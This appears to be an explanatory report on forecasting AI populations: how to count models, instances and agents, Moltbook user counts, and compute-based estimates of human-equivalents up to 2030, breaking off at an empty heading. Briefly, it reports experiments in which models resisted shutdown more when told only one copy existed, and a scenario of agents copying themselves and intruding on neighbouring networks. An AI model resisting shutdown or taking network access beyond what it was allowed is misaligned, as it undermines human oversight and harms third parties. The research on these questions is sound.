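# Forecasting culture and population in a world of many AI systems

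## What is being forecast, and what counts as one AI system

Forecasts of culture and population in a world of many AI systems are claims about how many systems will be running at a future date, what kinds they will be, and how quickly they will come and go. They also cover how the human population will change and which beliefs and habits will pass among people and machines. The methods come mostly from demography, the statistical study of populations, and from research on cultural transmission, the spread of norms, beliefs, skills and styles through learning rather than inheritance. Both fields were developed to study humans, each of whom has one body.

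Most AI systems today are large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to hold a conversation, write software or carry out long tasks. Training produces a set of numbers called weights. In this report, a *model* is one set of weights, and an *instance* is one running copy of it, with its own context and task. An *agent* is an instance, or several working together, that pursues a goal over many steps and can act through tools such as a web browser. A *lineage* is all the models and instances that descend from the same original training run.

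The demographic structure of a population covers its size, its composition, how members enter and exit, and who descends from whom. For people, composition means age, sex, occupation and place. For AI systems, it means which models are doing what, and for whom. Cultural structure covers who learns what from whom, and which norms and institutions outlast the individuals who started them. Populations with similar demographic structures can have different cultural structures. For example, children might learn a trade from their parents in one country and from a single national textbook in another. The two countries might have identical age pyramids, but an error in the textbook would reach every child in the second. A million instances of a single model are like the children in the second country, because they all got their habits from one training run.

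A population can also be very large and have almost no culture of its own. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, give the example of commercial chatbots, which serve billions of users but don't form lasting relationships with each other or influence one another over time. They argue that a population of agents counts as a society only if its members have their own objectives, shared rules, autonomy, and sustained interaction at scale, and they think no existing population has all of these.

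### The balancing equation

Demographers start from an identity:

N(t+1) = N(t) + births − deaths + net migration

N(t) is the population at the start of a period, and net migration is arrivals minus departures. A country that begins the year with 10,000,000 people and has 120,000 births, 90,000 deaths and 20,000 more arrivals than departures ends the year with 10,050,000.

This identity is true by definition, and it also holds for AI instances once somebody has decided what N counts. But demographers get their predictive power from regularities about people, not from the identity itself. These regularities are so familiar that nobody needs to state them, and they fail for AI instances.

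The number of women of childbearing age limits human births, and demographers can estimate that limit years ahead. The number of existing AI instances doesn't limit new ones in this way. An operator with enough chips can start ten thousand copies of a model as easily as one, so the limit depends on computing power and money (the next section calculates it). There is also no twenty-year lag between when an instance starts and when it can work.

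The usual accounting for migration also does not work for AI systems. When a person moves, one country loses a resident and another gains one, so net migration sums to zero over the whole world. An operator can send a copy of a model's weights to a data centre abroad and keep the original running at home, so one country can gain a system without the other losing one.

People are also either alive or dead, and they stay separate. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) write in *How to Count AIs* that AI systems can copy, split, merge, swarm and vanish. An instance can stop halfway through a task and resume a month later from its saved transcript. Two agents can pool their notes and continue as one, which lowers N without anything resembling a death. Even retirement may be reversible. Arbel and his co-authors note that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has committed to preserving its models'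 weights. So the accounts need at least one extra column for members that have stopped but could start again.

A headcount also doesn't measure speed. Everyone in a human population lives one year per calendar year, but an instance that works ten times as fast as a professional does ten professional-years of work in that time.

Forecasters habitually assume that deaths are roughly independent, and this is probably the habit that matters most for their error bars. Suppose 100,000 people each have a 1% chance of dying this year. The expected number of deaths is 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 31, so a forecast of "about 1,000" is very safe. Now suppose 100,000 instances all run on one model, and there is a 1% chance that the company retires the model this year. The expected number of retired instances is still 1,000, but the actual number will be either zero or 100,000, so the standard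 deviation is about 9,950.

### Projections, scenarios and forecasts

Writers on this subject use three kinds of statement about the future and often slide between them.

A projection is a calculation of what would follow if stated assumptions held, not a claim that they will. For example, Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic disclosed that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. If that number doubled every year, it would reach 480,000 in August 2030, and this calculation is correct whether or not the doubling happens.

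A scenario is a consistent description of one possible future, which people use to reason about consequences. Arbel and colleagues open with one set on a Saturday in 2030, when a phone app offers to speed up the user's home internet. The user taps "Yes", a Claude agent starts seventeen copies of itself, and cheap agents running on Qwen, an open Chinese model, probe the router and the neighbours' access points. Three months later the FBI calls, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Arbel and colleagues give the scenario no probability, and it doesn't need one, because it is meant to show that a court would have trouble saying which AI did it.

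A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a probability, that can be judged against events. In March 2026 Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, predicted that bots would not pass half of web traffic until the end of 2027. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that bots passed half in June 2026 by Cloudflare's own data, making 57.5% of page requests. Prince gave no probability that anyone could score, but he was wrong by his own company's measure. Nobody had settled what to count, and the French security group Thales dates the crossover to 2023, three years before he made the prediction.

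### One fleet, eight counts

The forecaster's first job is to choose a unit. An invented example shows how much the count depends on that choice. A company has one model and 10,000 servers. Each server holds a full copy of the weights and works on 50 tasks in parallel, and a task takes ten minutes on average. Instances work in teams of five, with one job per team. An instance works three times as fast as a human professional, but users throw away half of what it produces. The company has 100 million registered users.

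| Unit | Count | Good for | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1 | Ancestry, shared flaws, joint retirement | Hides the volume of activity |
| Loaded copies of the weights | 10,000 | Hardware and power needs | Matches neither tasks nor conversations |
| Instances running at once | 500,000 | Load, crowding, parallel work | Treats a trivial query and a hard project alike |
| Instances started per day | 72 million | Turnover | Sounds like a population but is a flow |
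| User accounts | 100 million | Reach, adoption | Includes idle and duplicate accounts |
| Agents | 100,000 | Responsibility, strategy, bargaining | Depends on where a team ends |
| Human-equivalents | 750,000 | Economic weight | Hides uneven skills and common origin |
| Digital minds | Anywhere from 0 to trillions | Moral questions | Rests on unsettled philosophy |

The hardware is the same in every row. One human-equivalent, the unit in the second-to-last row, is the amount of AI activity that does as much work as one human professional in the same time. The number of human-equivalents here is 500,000 × 3 × 0.5, or 750,000. The 72 million is 500,000 parallel slots times the 144 ten-minute periods in a day.

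We can't count AI systems by counting machines, because no piece of hardware corresponds to one interlocutor. As Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?*, one conversation can run over many graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing), with successive messages going to servers in different states, and one GPU can handle many conversations in parallel. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, raises the same difficulty for consciousness. Even if the computation behind one chat would produce a conscious mind when run alone, it is unclear what to make of many such computations interwoven on one cluster.

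### Counting minds

A digital mind is a computer system capable of subjective experience, and people disagree about whether any exist (a later section reports a survey of experts). Even if everyone agreed that some do, it would still be unclear how to count them. Beckmann and Butlin go through the candidates for what to count as one, and the invented fleet has a different population under each candidate.

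If we count each model as one mind, the whole fleet has a single mind. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects this option because a model is an abstract function, it doesn't change during a conversation as its instances do, and it behaves so differently across contexts that no single character fits it. A more popular candidate is what philosophers call the virtual instance, which is the model as it takes part in one conversation, wherever the computation happens. On this view, the fleet has 500,000 minds at once. But providers sometimes switch models during a conversation, say from a fast one to a slower reasoning one, and the user would then have talked to two minds. Chalmers prefers to count one mind for the whole thread of the conversation, even when the model changes.

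Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, thinks all of these are wrong. A language model produces text one token (roughly a word or part of a word) at a time, with one pass through the network for each. Birch argues that too little connects successive passes for anything to persist across them. On his view, the only plausible candidates for consciousness would be single passes or physical implementations. If a ten-minute instance produces 50 tokens a second, it makes 30,000 passes, and the fleet makes about two trillion a day.

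Beckmann and Butlin respond to Birch by describing how the network processes a conversation. At each token it stores internal vectors that later tokens look up, so information passes from earlier tokens to later ones as well as up through the layers. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 positions), each carrying a signal of 128 numbers. This shows that more than the transcript connects one step to the next. It is less clear that it shows a persisting mind, because an operator can delete the stored vectors and recompute them from the transcript and the weights, so Beckmann and Butlin have not fully answered Birch.

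They also propose two views of their own, based on evidence that models adopt fairly stable personas. The first counts each stretch of a conversation in which the model keeps to one persona as a separate system. The second groups all stretches with the same persona, across every conversation with the same model, into one system. This could reduce half a million conversations to one helpful assistant and a few stranger characters. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) notes that both views work only if personas are discrete and stable enough to tell apart. It also relays a list of six coherent ways to frame an AI's self: as weights, instance, collective, lineage, character, or the whole system with its surrounding software.

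Because the candidates are so far apart, a forecast of the number of digital minds is a forecast of something else, such as the number of instances, multiplied by a philosophical guess about how many minds each one counts as. It seems better to publish the two factors separately.

### Counting agents and counting work

Arbel and colleagues, who are lawyers and a philosopher, want to count AI systems because a penalty deters only if it falls on whoever did the deed. They set consciousness aside and propose counting clusters of AI activity that pursue a coherent set of goals. They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna and Anna always gets the blame, punishment doesn't deter Betty, so the law has to treat the twins as two. If each twin is content as long as either of them gets her way, the law has to treat them as one.

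It is unclear whether copies of one model are more like the selfish twins or the devoted ones. Arbel and his co-authors infer from experiments by Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, that at least some models extend their self-concern to copies. In the experiments, models that already resisted being shut down resisted more when their instructions said that the machine held the only copy of them. This evidence is thin, because the models may just have responded to a more dramatic prompt.

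Even with the goals known, the boundary of an agent can be arbitrary. The model Kimi K2.5 can direct a swarm of up to 100 sub-agents on a single request, so a forecaster could count 1 agent or 101. An agent may also get new weights, instructions and memories over time, and it isn't obvious when it has become a new agent. Some things people call agents hardly act on their own. Lee and colleagues give the example of trading programs on financial exchanges, which rigidly follow strategies their owners wrote. They describe the result as a society of trading firms, and by that reasoning forecasters should count the firms.

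Counting in human-equivalents avoids most of these problems. A swarm of 101 instances that finishes one professional's work counts as one professional, paused instances count as nothing, and fast ones count for more. But the unit leaves out what makes a population more than a workforce. The fleet's 750,000 human-equivalents may not be able to do a plumber's job, and they don't vote, have children or retire individually. They also all come from one training run, so they may all share the same flaw. A forecast in human-equivalents should therefore also give the number of lineages.

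None of the units is correct for every purpose, and some philosophers now agree. Beckmann and Butlin mention an argument by Jones and co-authors that language models can be counted at different levels in different contexts.

### Present-day counts

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened on 27 January 2026, is a good test case because many people have tried to count its users. Early on, it claimed 1.5 million registered agents. Wiz, a cloud security company, found the site's database open to anyone and reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that these agents belonged to about 17,000 humans, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop, and the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a human with a script. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) records that the homepage later advertised more than 2.8 million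 agents.

Counting only active accounts gives a smaller population. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found 184,909 accounts that had posted or commented at least once by 6 October 2026, about 12% of the 1.5 million. The busiest week had around 124,000 active accounts. Weekly activity then fell by more than a factor of ten, which puts it below 12,400, and new arrivals dropped to a few tens a day. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) reports another crawl, which had already found 175,036 agents by 29 March. This fits the drop in new arrivals, since nearly all the active accounts had appeared within the first two months.

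The right population figure for Moltbook, whether 2.8 million, 185,000, 12,000 or 17,000, depends on whether a study is about what agents post, which calls for counting active accounts, or who is behind them, which calls for counting owners. Even the owner count may be unreliable. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) identified 18,651 owner accounts on the social network X, of which 30.9% had no followers and may be throwaways. It also found that 31% of 22,020 early agents had names from a batch, such as the 167 called "coalition_node" plus a number. No count of accounts shows how many models wrote the posts. The agents run on OpenClaw, free software that, according to Axios' *The bot population bomb*, carries out tasks by using larger models like ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, so the whole site may come from a handful of model lineages.

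Exits are just as hard to define. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that 92.7% of Moltbook agents with at least five actions stopped within a 40-day window, compared with roughly 40–50% churn on Reddit, the human site Moltbook imitates. These accounts have only become inactive. The owner may have switched the software off or set it to work on something else, and could bring it back at any time. A demographer who counted these exits as deaths would expect the population to vanish.

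Anthropic's 30,000 is in some ways a better number because it counts agents running at the same time, on one platform, on real work, so it doesn't build up dead accounts. (Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives the figure as "over 30,000".) Mint also reports that Anthropic's monitors analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If all of those came from the same 30,000 agents, each made a decision about every 80 seconds, day and night. These figures don't show how many human researchers the agents are equivalent to, because a decision could be anything from opening a file to making a breakthrough.

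The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that studies advanced AI. Its paper *How are AI Agents used?* analysed 177,436 tools for agents, such as a connection to a calendar or a cryptocurrency wallet, that developers had published in a common format by February 2026. Over a year, the number of tools rose 35-fold, from about 5,000 to 177,000, and downloads rose 175-fold, from 80,000 to 14 million. The data are useful for tracking the agent population's composition, since they show that tools that let agents act, rather than just read or analyse, went from 24% to 65% of downloads over 16 months. They are a poor proxy for the number of agents, because an agent can use many tools and share each of them with many other agents. The two growth rates also differ widely, and there is no basis for treating either as the growth rate of the agent population.

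Dollar figures may be the only current way to estimate AI work in human-equivalents, and the estimates are rough. Osmonbekov cites the data firm PitchBook's estimate that AI agents now handle about 1% of the roughly $20 trillion of work suitable for them, or $200 billion. He also cites an estimate from the startup Forsy that deployed agents generate $36 billion of value a year. If the PitchBook figure is also annual, and a professional costs $100,000 a year, these amounts equal 2 million and 360,000 professional-years, a more than fivefold difference. If AI work sells for far less than human wages, Forsy's figure understates the amount of work.

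The popular forecasts look very loose compared with these counts. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has predicted "billions of these agents". Chopra (2025), in *The Invisible Economy*, expects tens of billions within a decade. The investor Rohit Krishnan, quoted by Axios, thinks that with any meaningful use "you get to a trillion agents very quickly", which is 125 for each person alive. None of the three defines an agent. If an agent is an instance started at some point in a year, the invented fleet above would produce 26 billion by itself, already reaching the tens of billions that Chopra expects within a decade. If an agent is a human-equivalent running around the clock, tens of billions would have several times the working capacity of humanity. Chopra does recognize the problem and calls for a census of agents, arguing that nobody has the population data to simulate an economy that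 people and agents share.

### A question precise enough to score

Here is one way to write the question so that a forecaster can lose:

> How many human-equivalents of AI activity will run at once worldwide, on average, during 2030, and what is the smallest number of lineages that will together supply 90% of that activity?

The first half needs a rule for measuring work. One human-hour is finished work that would take a professional in the field an hour and that the person or system requesting it accepts. Work that agents do for other agents counts only as part of the final product, so splitting a job among a hundred sub-agents doesn't inflate the total. The answer is the total human-hours for the year divided by 8,760, the number of hours in 2030. If AI systems do 876 billion human-hours of work that year, the answer is 100 million.

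The count depends on the divisor. Humans work around 2,000 hours a year, so dividing by 2,000 gives 438 million "workers" for the same activity. The divisor also affects the starting point in 2026. The money-based estimates of 360,000 and 2 million professional-years become roughly 80,000 and 460,000 human-equivalents running around the clock.

A panel named in advance would have to do the measuring. It could sample tasks from the largest providers, pay professionals to do the same tasks, time them, and scale up from the sample. The estimate would be crude, perhaps accurate to within a factor of three. The definition also leaves out companionship, idle chat and everything on Moltbook, which is a real drawback for anyone interested in culture.

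A model fine-tuned from an older one stays in the older one's lineage. A model trained from scratch on another model's outputs starts a new lineage, even though it may pick up much of the other's style. The definition treats this as cultural transmission between lineages rather than descent.

Because the measurement is crude, forecasters should spread their probability over orders of magnitude: under 1 million, 1–10 million, 10–100 million, 100 million to 1 billion, 1–10 billion, and above that. A standard score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the correct range. A forecaster who gave that range 40% scores −0.92, one who spread the probability evenly over all six ranges scores −1.79, and one who gave it zero scores minus infinity. Forecasters can also divide the number of lineages into ranges (say 1–2, 3–5, 6–10, 11–20 and more than 20), and should give a probability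 for each combination of population range and lineage range. The number of lineages matters because if 100 million human-equivalents come from three lineages of equal size, retiring one removes a third of the population, compared with one-fortieth if there are forty.

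## Estimating how many AI systems could run

Most estimates of a future AI population begin with the chips that would run it. The standard method is a division:

human-equivalents = available inference compute ÷ compute needed for one human-equivalent

Inference compute is the computing power used to run trained models, not to train them. It is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can do each second (FLOP/s).

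Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a simple estimate of how many copies of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could run on the chips used to train it. He assumed that training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 115 days, or about 10 million seconds, so the chips must have done about 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Generating one token takes roughly two FLOP for each parameter (each number in the weights). Davidson put GPT-4 at about 500 billion parameters, so each token takes about 10^12 FLOP and the chips can generate about 3 million tokens a second. He treated 10 tokens a second as human pace, so the chips could run about 300,000 copies at that pace.

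Davidson then assumed that each new generation of GPT would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data. Training compute would rise 100-fold with each generation, but the compute needed to generate each token would rise only tenfold. The number of copies that could run on the training chips would therefore grow tenfold, to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6.

### What goes into the division

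Forecasters can estimate the available compute by dividing a training run's total FLOP by its length in seconds, as Davidson did. Developers rarely train for more than 180 days, because the hardware and methods would be out of date by the end, and 100 days is common. The result is a lower bound, because a developer also needs chips to serve customers during training. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks computing power, OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving its products and research. A developer with that split could run roughly twice as many copies if it stopped all research.

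Forecasters can also count the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds on 8-bit arithmetic.

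The cost of a token is harder to forecast, because nobody knows how large future models will be. It could rise in proportion to training compute, or with the square root of training compute, as Davidson assumed, since research on training suggests splitting extra compute equally between parameters and data. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the cost would stay roughly flat, because efficiency gains would offset the growth in size. He pointed out that GPT-4 cost less to use than GPT-3 had at its release. He expected perhaps 100 million human-equivalents once AI could do any remote job, and soon afterwards copies running at more than ten times human speed.

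The token rate treated as human pace is mostly a convention. People type about 52 words a minute, or 1.16 tokens a second, assuming each token is three-quarters of a word. Aschenbrenner used 100 tokens a minute for a person's inner monologue, or about 1.66 a second. Average reading speed is 5.28 tokens a second. Davidson's benchmark is a deliberately generous total for everything a person writes, says and thinks. It equals 13.33 tokens a second if we take it as 10 words a second rather than 10 tokens. Using the slowest benchmark instead of the fastest multiplies the estimated AI population by eleven.

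The brain anchor uses estimates of the human brain's computation instead of token counts. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do what a human brain does, given the right software, which he warned may be very hard to create. An H100 does about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. On this anchor, the chips running at the end of 2025 could support the equivalent of about 16 million human brains if the chips ran at full speed and the right software existed.

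The last input is capability per token, meaning how much work a model gets out of each token relative to the human benchmark. It belongs in the top half of the full formula:

human-equivalents = (compute × capability per token) ÷ (FLOP per token × human tokens per second)

A capability of 0.1 means that the model needs ten times as many tokens to finish the same work, so the population is a tenth as large. Dividing by capability instead of multiplying, an easy mistake, would make worse models yield more workers. Forecasters could measure capability and human pace together. If a model takes 480,000 tokens to do work that takes a professional an hour, it uses about 133 tokens for each second of the professional's time. A pace of 13.33 tokens per second with a capability of 0.1 gives the same population as a pace of 133 with a capability of 1.

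### A 2030 estimate from 2024

A calculation published in 2024 applied this method to 2030, assuming that the year's largest training run would produce a system able to do virtually any professional's work. The estimate is now historical, but it shows how much results can differ between assumptions that all look reasonable. It started from a projection that the run would use 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP, limited by electricity. That is about 9,000 times the 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP used for GPT-4. Spread over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it equals 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. The results below assume a human pace of 13.33 tokens a second.

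The first case assumes that the compute needed to generate a token rises in proportion to training compute. GPT-3's training took about 900 billion times as much compute as generating one token does. If every model has the same ratio, the training chips can generate 900 billion tokens in 100 days. That is 104,167 tokens a second, or 7,814 human-equivalents. The size of the training run doesn't affect this number, because a developer with a thousand times the compute also needs a thousand times as much for each token. The number is sensitive to the choice of reference model, since GPT-4's ratio gives about 52,000 human-equivalents, or 518,000 if only a tenth of its weights are active for each token.

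On the brain anchor we divide 2.2 × 10^22 by 10^15 and get 22 million.

If the compute needed per token stays constant instead, we can scale up from actual use. OpenAI had an estimated 26 million daily users in 2024, each sending 15 queries with answers of 2,000 tokens. That is about 9 million tokens a second, or 675,000 human-equivalents. With 9,000 times as much compute, there would be about 6.1 billion human-equivalents.

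| Capability per token | Cost rises with training compute | Brain anchor | Cost per token stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,814 | 22 million | 6.1 billion |
| 0.1 | 781 | 2.2 million | 610 million |
| 0.01 | 78 | 220,000 | 61 million |
| 0.001 | 8 | 22,000 | 6.1 million |

The top row alone spans a factor of nearly 800,000, from a small town's worth of professionals to about three-quarters of the number of people alive today. Each human-equivalent works around the clock.

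A separate estimate based on chip counts gave a middling answer. Its assumptions were that one company would have 102 million H100-equivalents in 2030, that an H100 generates 256 tokens a second running GPT-4, and that the 2030 model would have 100 times as many parameters as GPT-4 and run at a hundredth of the speed. The chips would then generate 261 million tokens a second, or about 20 million human-equivalents. This mildly supports the estimate of tens of millions because it doesn't use the brain anchor, though it does depend on the square-root assumption about model size.

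### One laboratory's chips or the world's

All these 2030 figures are for a single developer. The reason given was that rivals would outbid the developer for other people's chips, and that a government with such a system would keep it on its own secure machines.

A commenter disagreed, arguing that a company whose AI can do any remote job could outbid everyone else for chips, because it can turn them directly into revenue and use the proceeds to rent more. If two companies had such systems, they would bid against each other, and the chips would run human-level AI whoever won. The commenter therefore wanted the estimate to use all the world's compute, and thought the one-developer figure would hold for only a few months. The commenter also preferred a brain anchor of 10^14 FLOP/s, which makes every brain-based figure ten times larger.

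This seems right except for a secretive government or a very cautious company, and there are already small signs of it. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. A population estimate for the whole world is therefore about seven to ten times the estimate for one leading developer, or 13 to 20 times if the developer was using only half of its chips for inference.

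Anthropic and OpenAI could come to hold most of the world's compute. If they together have 20% of it now and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, they will have about 80% within five years.

### Many copies or fast ones

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that the chips used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each at 10 to 100 times human speed, given the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. Each million instances would be 10 to 100 million human-equivalents. Dean (2025) makes a much more detailed estimate in *Compute Forecast*, part of AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. He expects the leading company at the end of 2027 to use 6% of its compute to run about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed.

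One calculation from Dean's forecast gives 50 million human-equivalents. Dean's table for the last quarter of 2027 has 600,000 copies running at 430 tokens a second each, which is only 19 million human-equivalents at 13.33 tokens a second per human-equivalent. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than two, even though they come from the same forecast. The first estimate uses 6% of one company's compute, or about 1% of the 100 million H100-equivalents that Dean expects in the world by then. If all the world's chips did the same work equally well, they could support around 5 billion human-equivalents.

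His hardware forecast has held up well so far. He predicted 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, close to the 20 million that Epoch AI later counted as sold. The rest is more speculative. He labels the breakdown that includes the 6% a best guess, and his population figure depends on AI researchers improving efficiency so fast that the best model shrinks from 10 trillion to 2 trillion parameters within the year.

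Dean also shows that making each copy faster reduces the number of copies more than proportionally. To generate each token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, along with the stored vectors for the conversation so far. Many conversations can share one fetch of the weights. On 1,000 of the specialised chips Dean expects for 2027, a 10-trillion-parameter model leaves each chip with memory for 440 conversations. Counting each conversation as a copy, 440,000 copies can run at 45 tokens a second each. An operator who wants speed could spread each instance of the weights over ten chips and give it only ten conversations, which yields 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. Each copy is 30 times faster, but total output falls from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. The chips needed for a million fast copies could therefore probably run more than fifty million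 copies at a fiftieth of the speed.

### Capacity in 2026

Forecasters no longer need to guess today's capacity from training runs. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models how fast the world's Blackwell chips, Nvidia's main product line in 2025, could run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. Epoch AI adjusted the calculation to match 111 real test runs of the model's predecessor. By the end of 2025 there were 3.4 million of these chips, with roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The answer depends heavily on how much text the model has to read before it writes. Dividing by 13.33 turns Epoch AI's figures into human-equivalents:

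| Tokens read and written per request | Output tokens per second | Human-equivalents at capability 1 | At capability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 (general use) | 20 billion | 1.5 billion | 15 million |
| 25,000 and 1,000 (typical coding agent) | 6 billion | 450 million | 4.5 million |
| 128,000 and 1,000 (long agent session) | 500 million | 38 million | 375,000 |

Including the other 60% of the world's computing power would multiply these figures by up to 2.5 if those chips ran AI systems equally well, but the older ones are much worse at it.

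The new inputs raise the estimates, mainly because they all but rule out the assumption behind the 7,814, which is that the compute needed to run a model grows in proportion to the compute used to train it. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 24 times as much as GPT-4's. Under that assumption, each token from the newest models would also take 24 times as much compute. But Kimi K2.6, which does about as well as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's capability index, uses only 32 billion of its parameters for each token. That takes 64 billion FLOP, not counting the compute for attending to earlier text in the conversation, or about a sixteenth of what Davidson assumed for GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

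But flat or falling costs per token don't prove that the population is in the billions. Kimi K2.6 can't do most professionals' jobs however many tokens it uses, so its capability per token on those jobs is zero. The models that come closest to doing those jobs are also bigger. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5.5, which costs 7.5 times as much per token as Kimi K2.6, is significantly larger.

Estimates of digital workers on current hardware differ for the same reason. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, found that OpenAI alone had enough inference compute for tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. The blogger caseymilkweed, in *Compute as People*, estimated from model prices that half an hour on an H100 matches an hour of expert labour, on tasks that models can already do. At that rate, the half of OpenAI's compute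 used for inference at the end of 2025, about 870,000 H100-equivalents, could do the work of only 1.7 million experts.

Actual use suggests a low capability per token. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second, counting both input and output. If there are eight input tokens for every output token, output is about 560 million tokens a second, or 42 million human-equivalents at capability 1. The money-based estimates in the previous section were between 80,000 and 460,000. The two methods agree only if the average token does between 1/500 and 1/90 of the work that the human benchmark implies. Much of the traffic is chat and search summaries that nobody would hire a professional to write, so this fraction is an imperfect measure of the models' ability. Still, it suggests that the bottom rows of the 2030 table deserve at least as much attention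 as the top one.

01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, estimates 6.8 million "AI workers" for early 2026, partly by dividing about $90 billion of yearly AI revenue by the price of a worker's tokens. Each worker generates 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week, so the 6.8 million are equivalent to about 1.5 million running around the clock. This lower number lies between the money-based and token-based figures, as we would expect from a method that counts all AI revenue as payment for work.

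Extending these estimates to 2030 requires choosing a growth rate. In Epoch AI's model, inference capacity for a fixed AI model grows 3.4-fold a year, or about 450-fold over the five years to the end of 2030. In a later measurement from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year and capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold. Over five years, those rates give factors of about 120 and 2,100. With the middle factor of 450, the coding-agent row becomes 200 billion human-equivalents at capability 1 and 2 billion at 0.01. The next section discusses whether this growth can last until 2030 or beyond.

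### Why the result is a ceiling

The number of AI systems running depends on demand as well as chip capacity. Epoch AI estimated demand by assuming that every software engineer who uses AI daily uses as much as engineers at Meta or Apple do. This gives 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second, which is well within capacity if the requests are short but may exceed it if they are long agent sessions. Google's token traffic and the total for all providers have been growing about tenfold a year, tripling relative to capacity each year. If demand is now 1 billion tokens a second and capacity is 6 billion, demand will reach capacity in about 20 months at these growth rates.

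After that, the supply of chips rather than demand would limit the population, and there are signs that this has begun. Anthropic has cut usage quotas at peak hours, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* describes developers' complaints about rate limits. A shortage would also change which models make up the population. Epoch AI expects high prices to push everyday users towards smaller models, while large ones continue to be used for coding and other lucrative work.

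The limit on electricity is harder to raise. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* works in the opposite direction, assuming that AI does some fraction of the global workforce's work and estimating how much energy that would take. A benchmark described in Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) makes this easier to estimate. It replays recorded coding sessions on a system to find the largest number of agents the system can serve at once at an acceptable speed. NVIDIA reports 61,400 agents per megawatt on its GB300 Blackwell chips, running the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 2,600 on the older H200.

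A billion such agents would draw 16 gigawatts on GB300s and 385 gigawatts on H200s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the AI chips it tracks would together draw over 10 gigawatts. These figures leave out cooling, networking and ordinary processors, so the actual power needed is higher. The actual gap between the two chips may be smaller, because NVIDIA tuned the GB300 system while Artificial Analysis set up the H200.

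Dividing a chip's FLOP/s by the FLOP needed per token overestimates its output, because memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can fetch data, also limits speed. A rack of 72 GB200 chips, another Blackwell model, has a peak speed of 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At 64 billion FLOP per token it should process 11 million tokens a second, but Epoch AI's adjusted estimate for general use is 400,000 output tokens, 28 times fewer. The model reads eight tokens for each one it writes, which explains a factor of nine. The remaining factor of about three comes from memory traffic, the work of looking back through the conversation, and inefficiency. Output falls much further in long sessions, because conversations can share the model's weights but each needs its own stored vectors, which accumulate with every token.

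Even an operator with spare chips may not want more copies. Dean projects that the leading company would run AI researchers on only 6% of its compute, because that would already give it more research labour than it could use. Another 35% would go to the researchers' experiments, and adding researchers would only lengthen the wait for experiments. Shortages of laboratories, machines or customers could limit the use of AI workers in other fields in the same way.

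The number of people available to check the work could also limit the AI population. There are about 30 million software engineers in the world. If each supervised ten coding agents, there would be 300 million agents, fewer than the 450 million human-equivalents that Blackwell chips could in principle already support in coding work. But operators could have other models do the checking, probably at little extra cost. If a model that costs a tenth as much to run checked half of all the tokens, as Dean supposes, the compute bill would rise by only 5%. So human supervision would limit the population only while operators, customers or regulators insist on it.

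## Projecting growth, turnover and common ancestry

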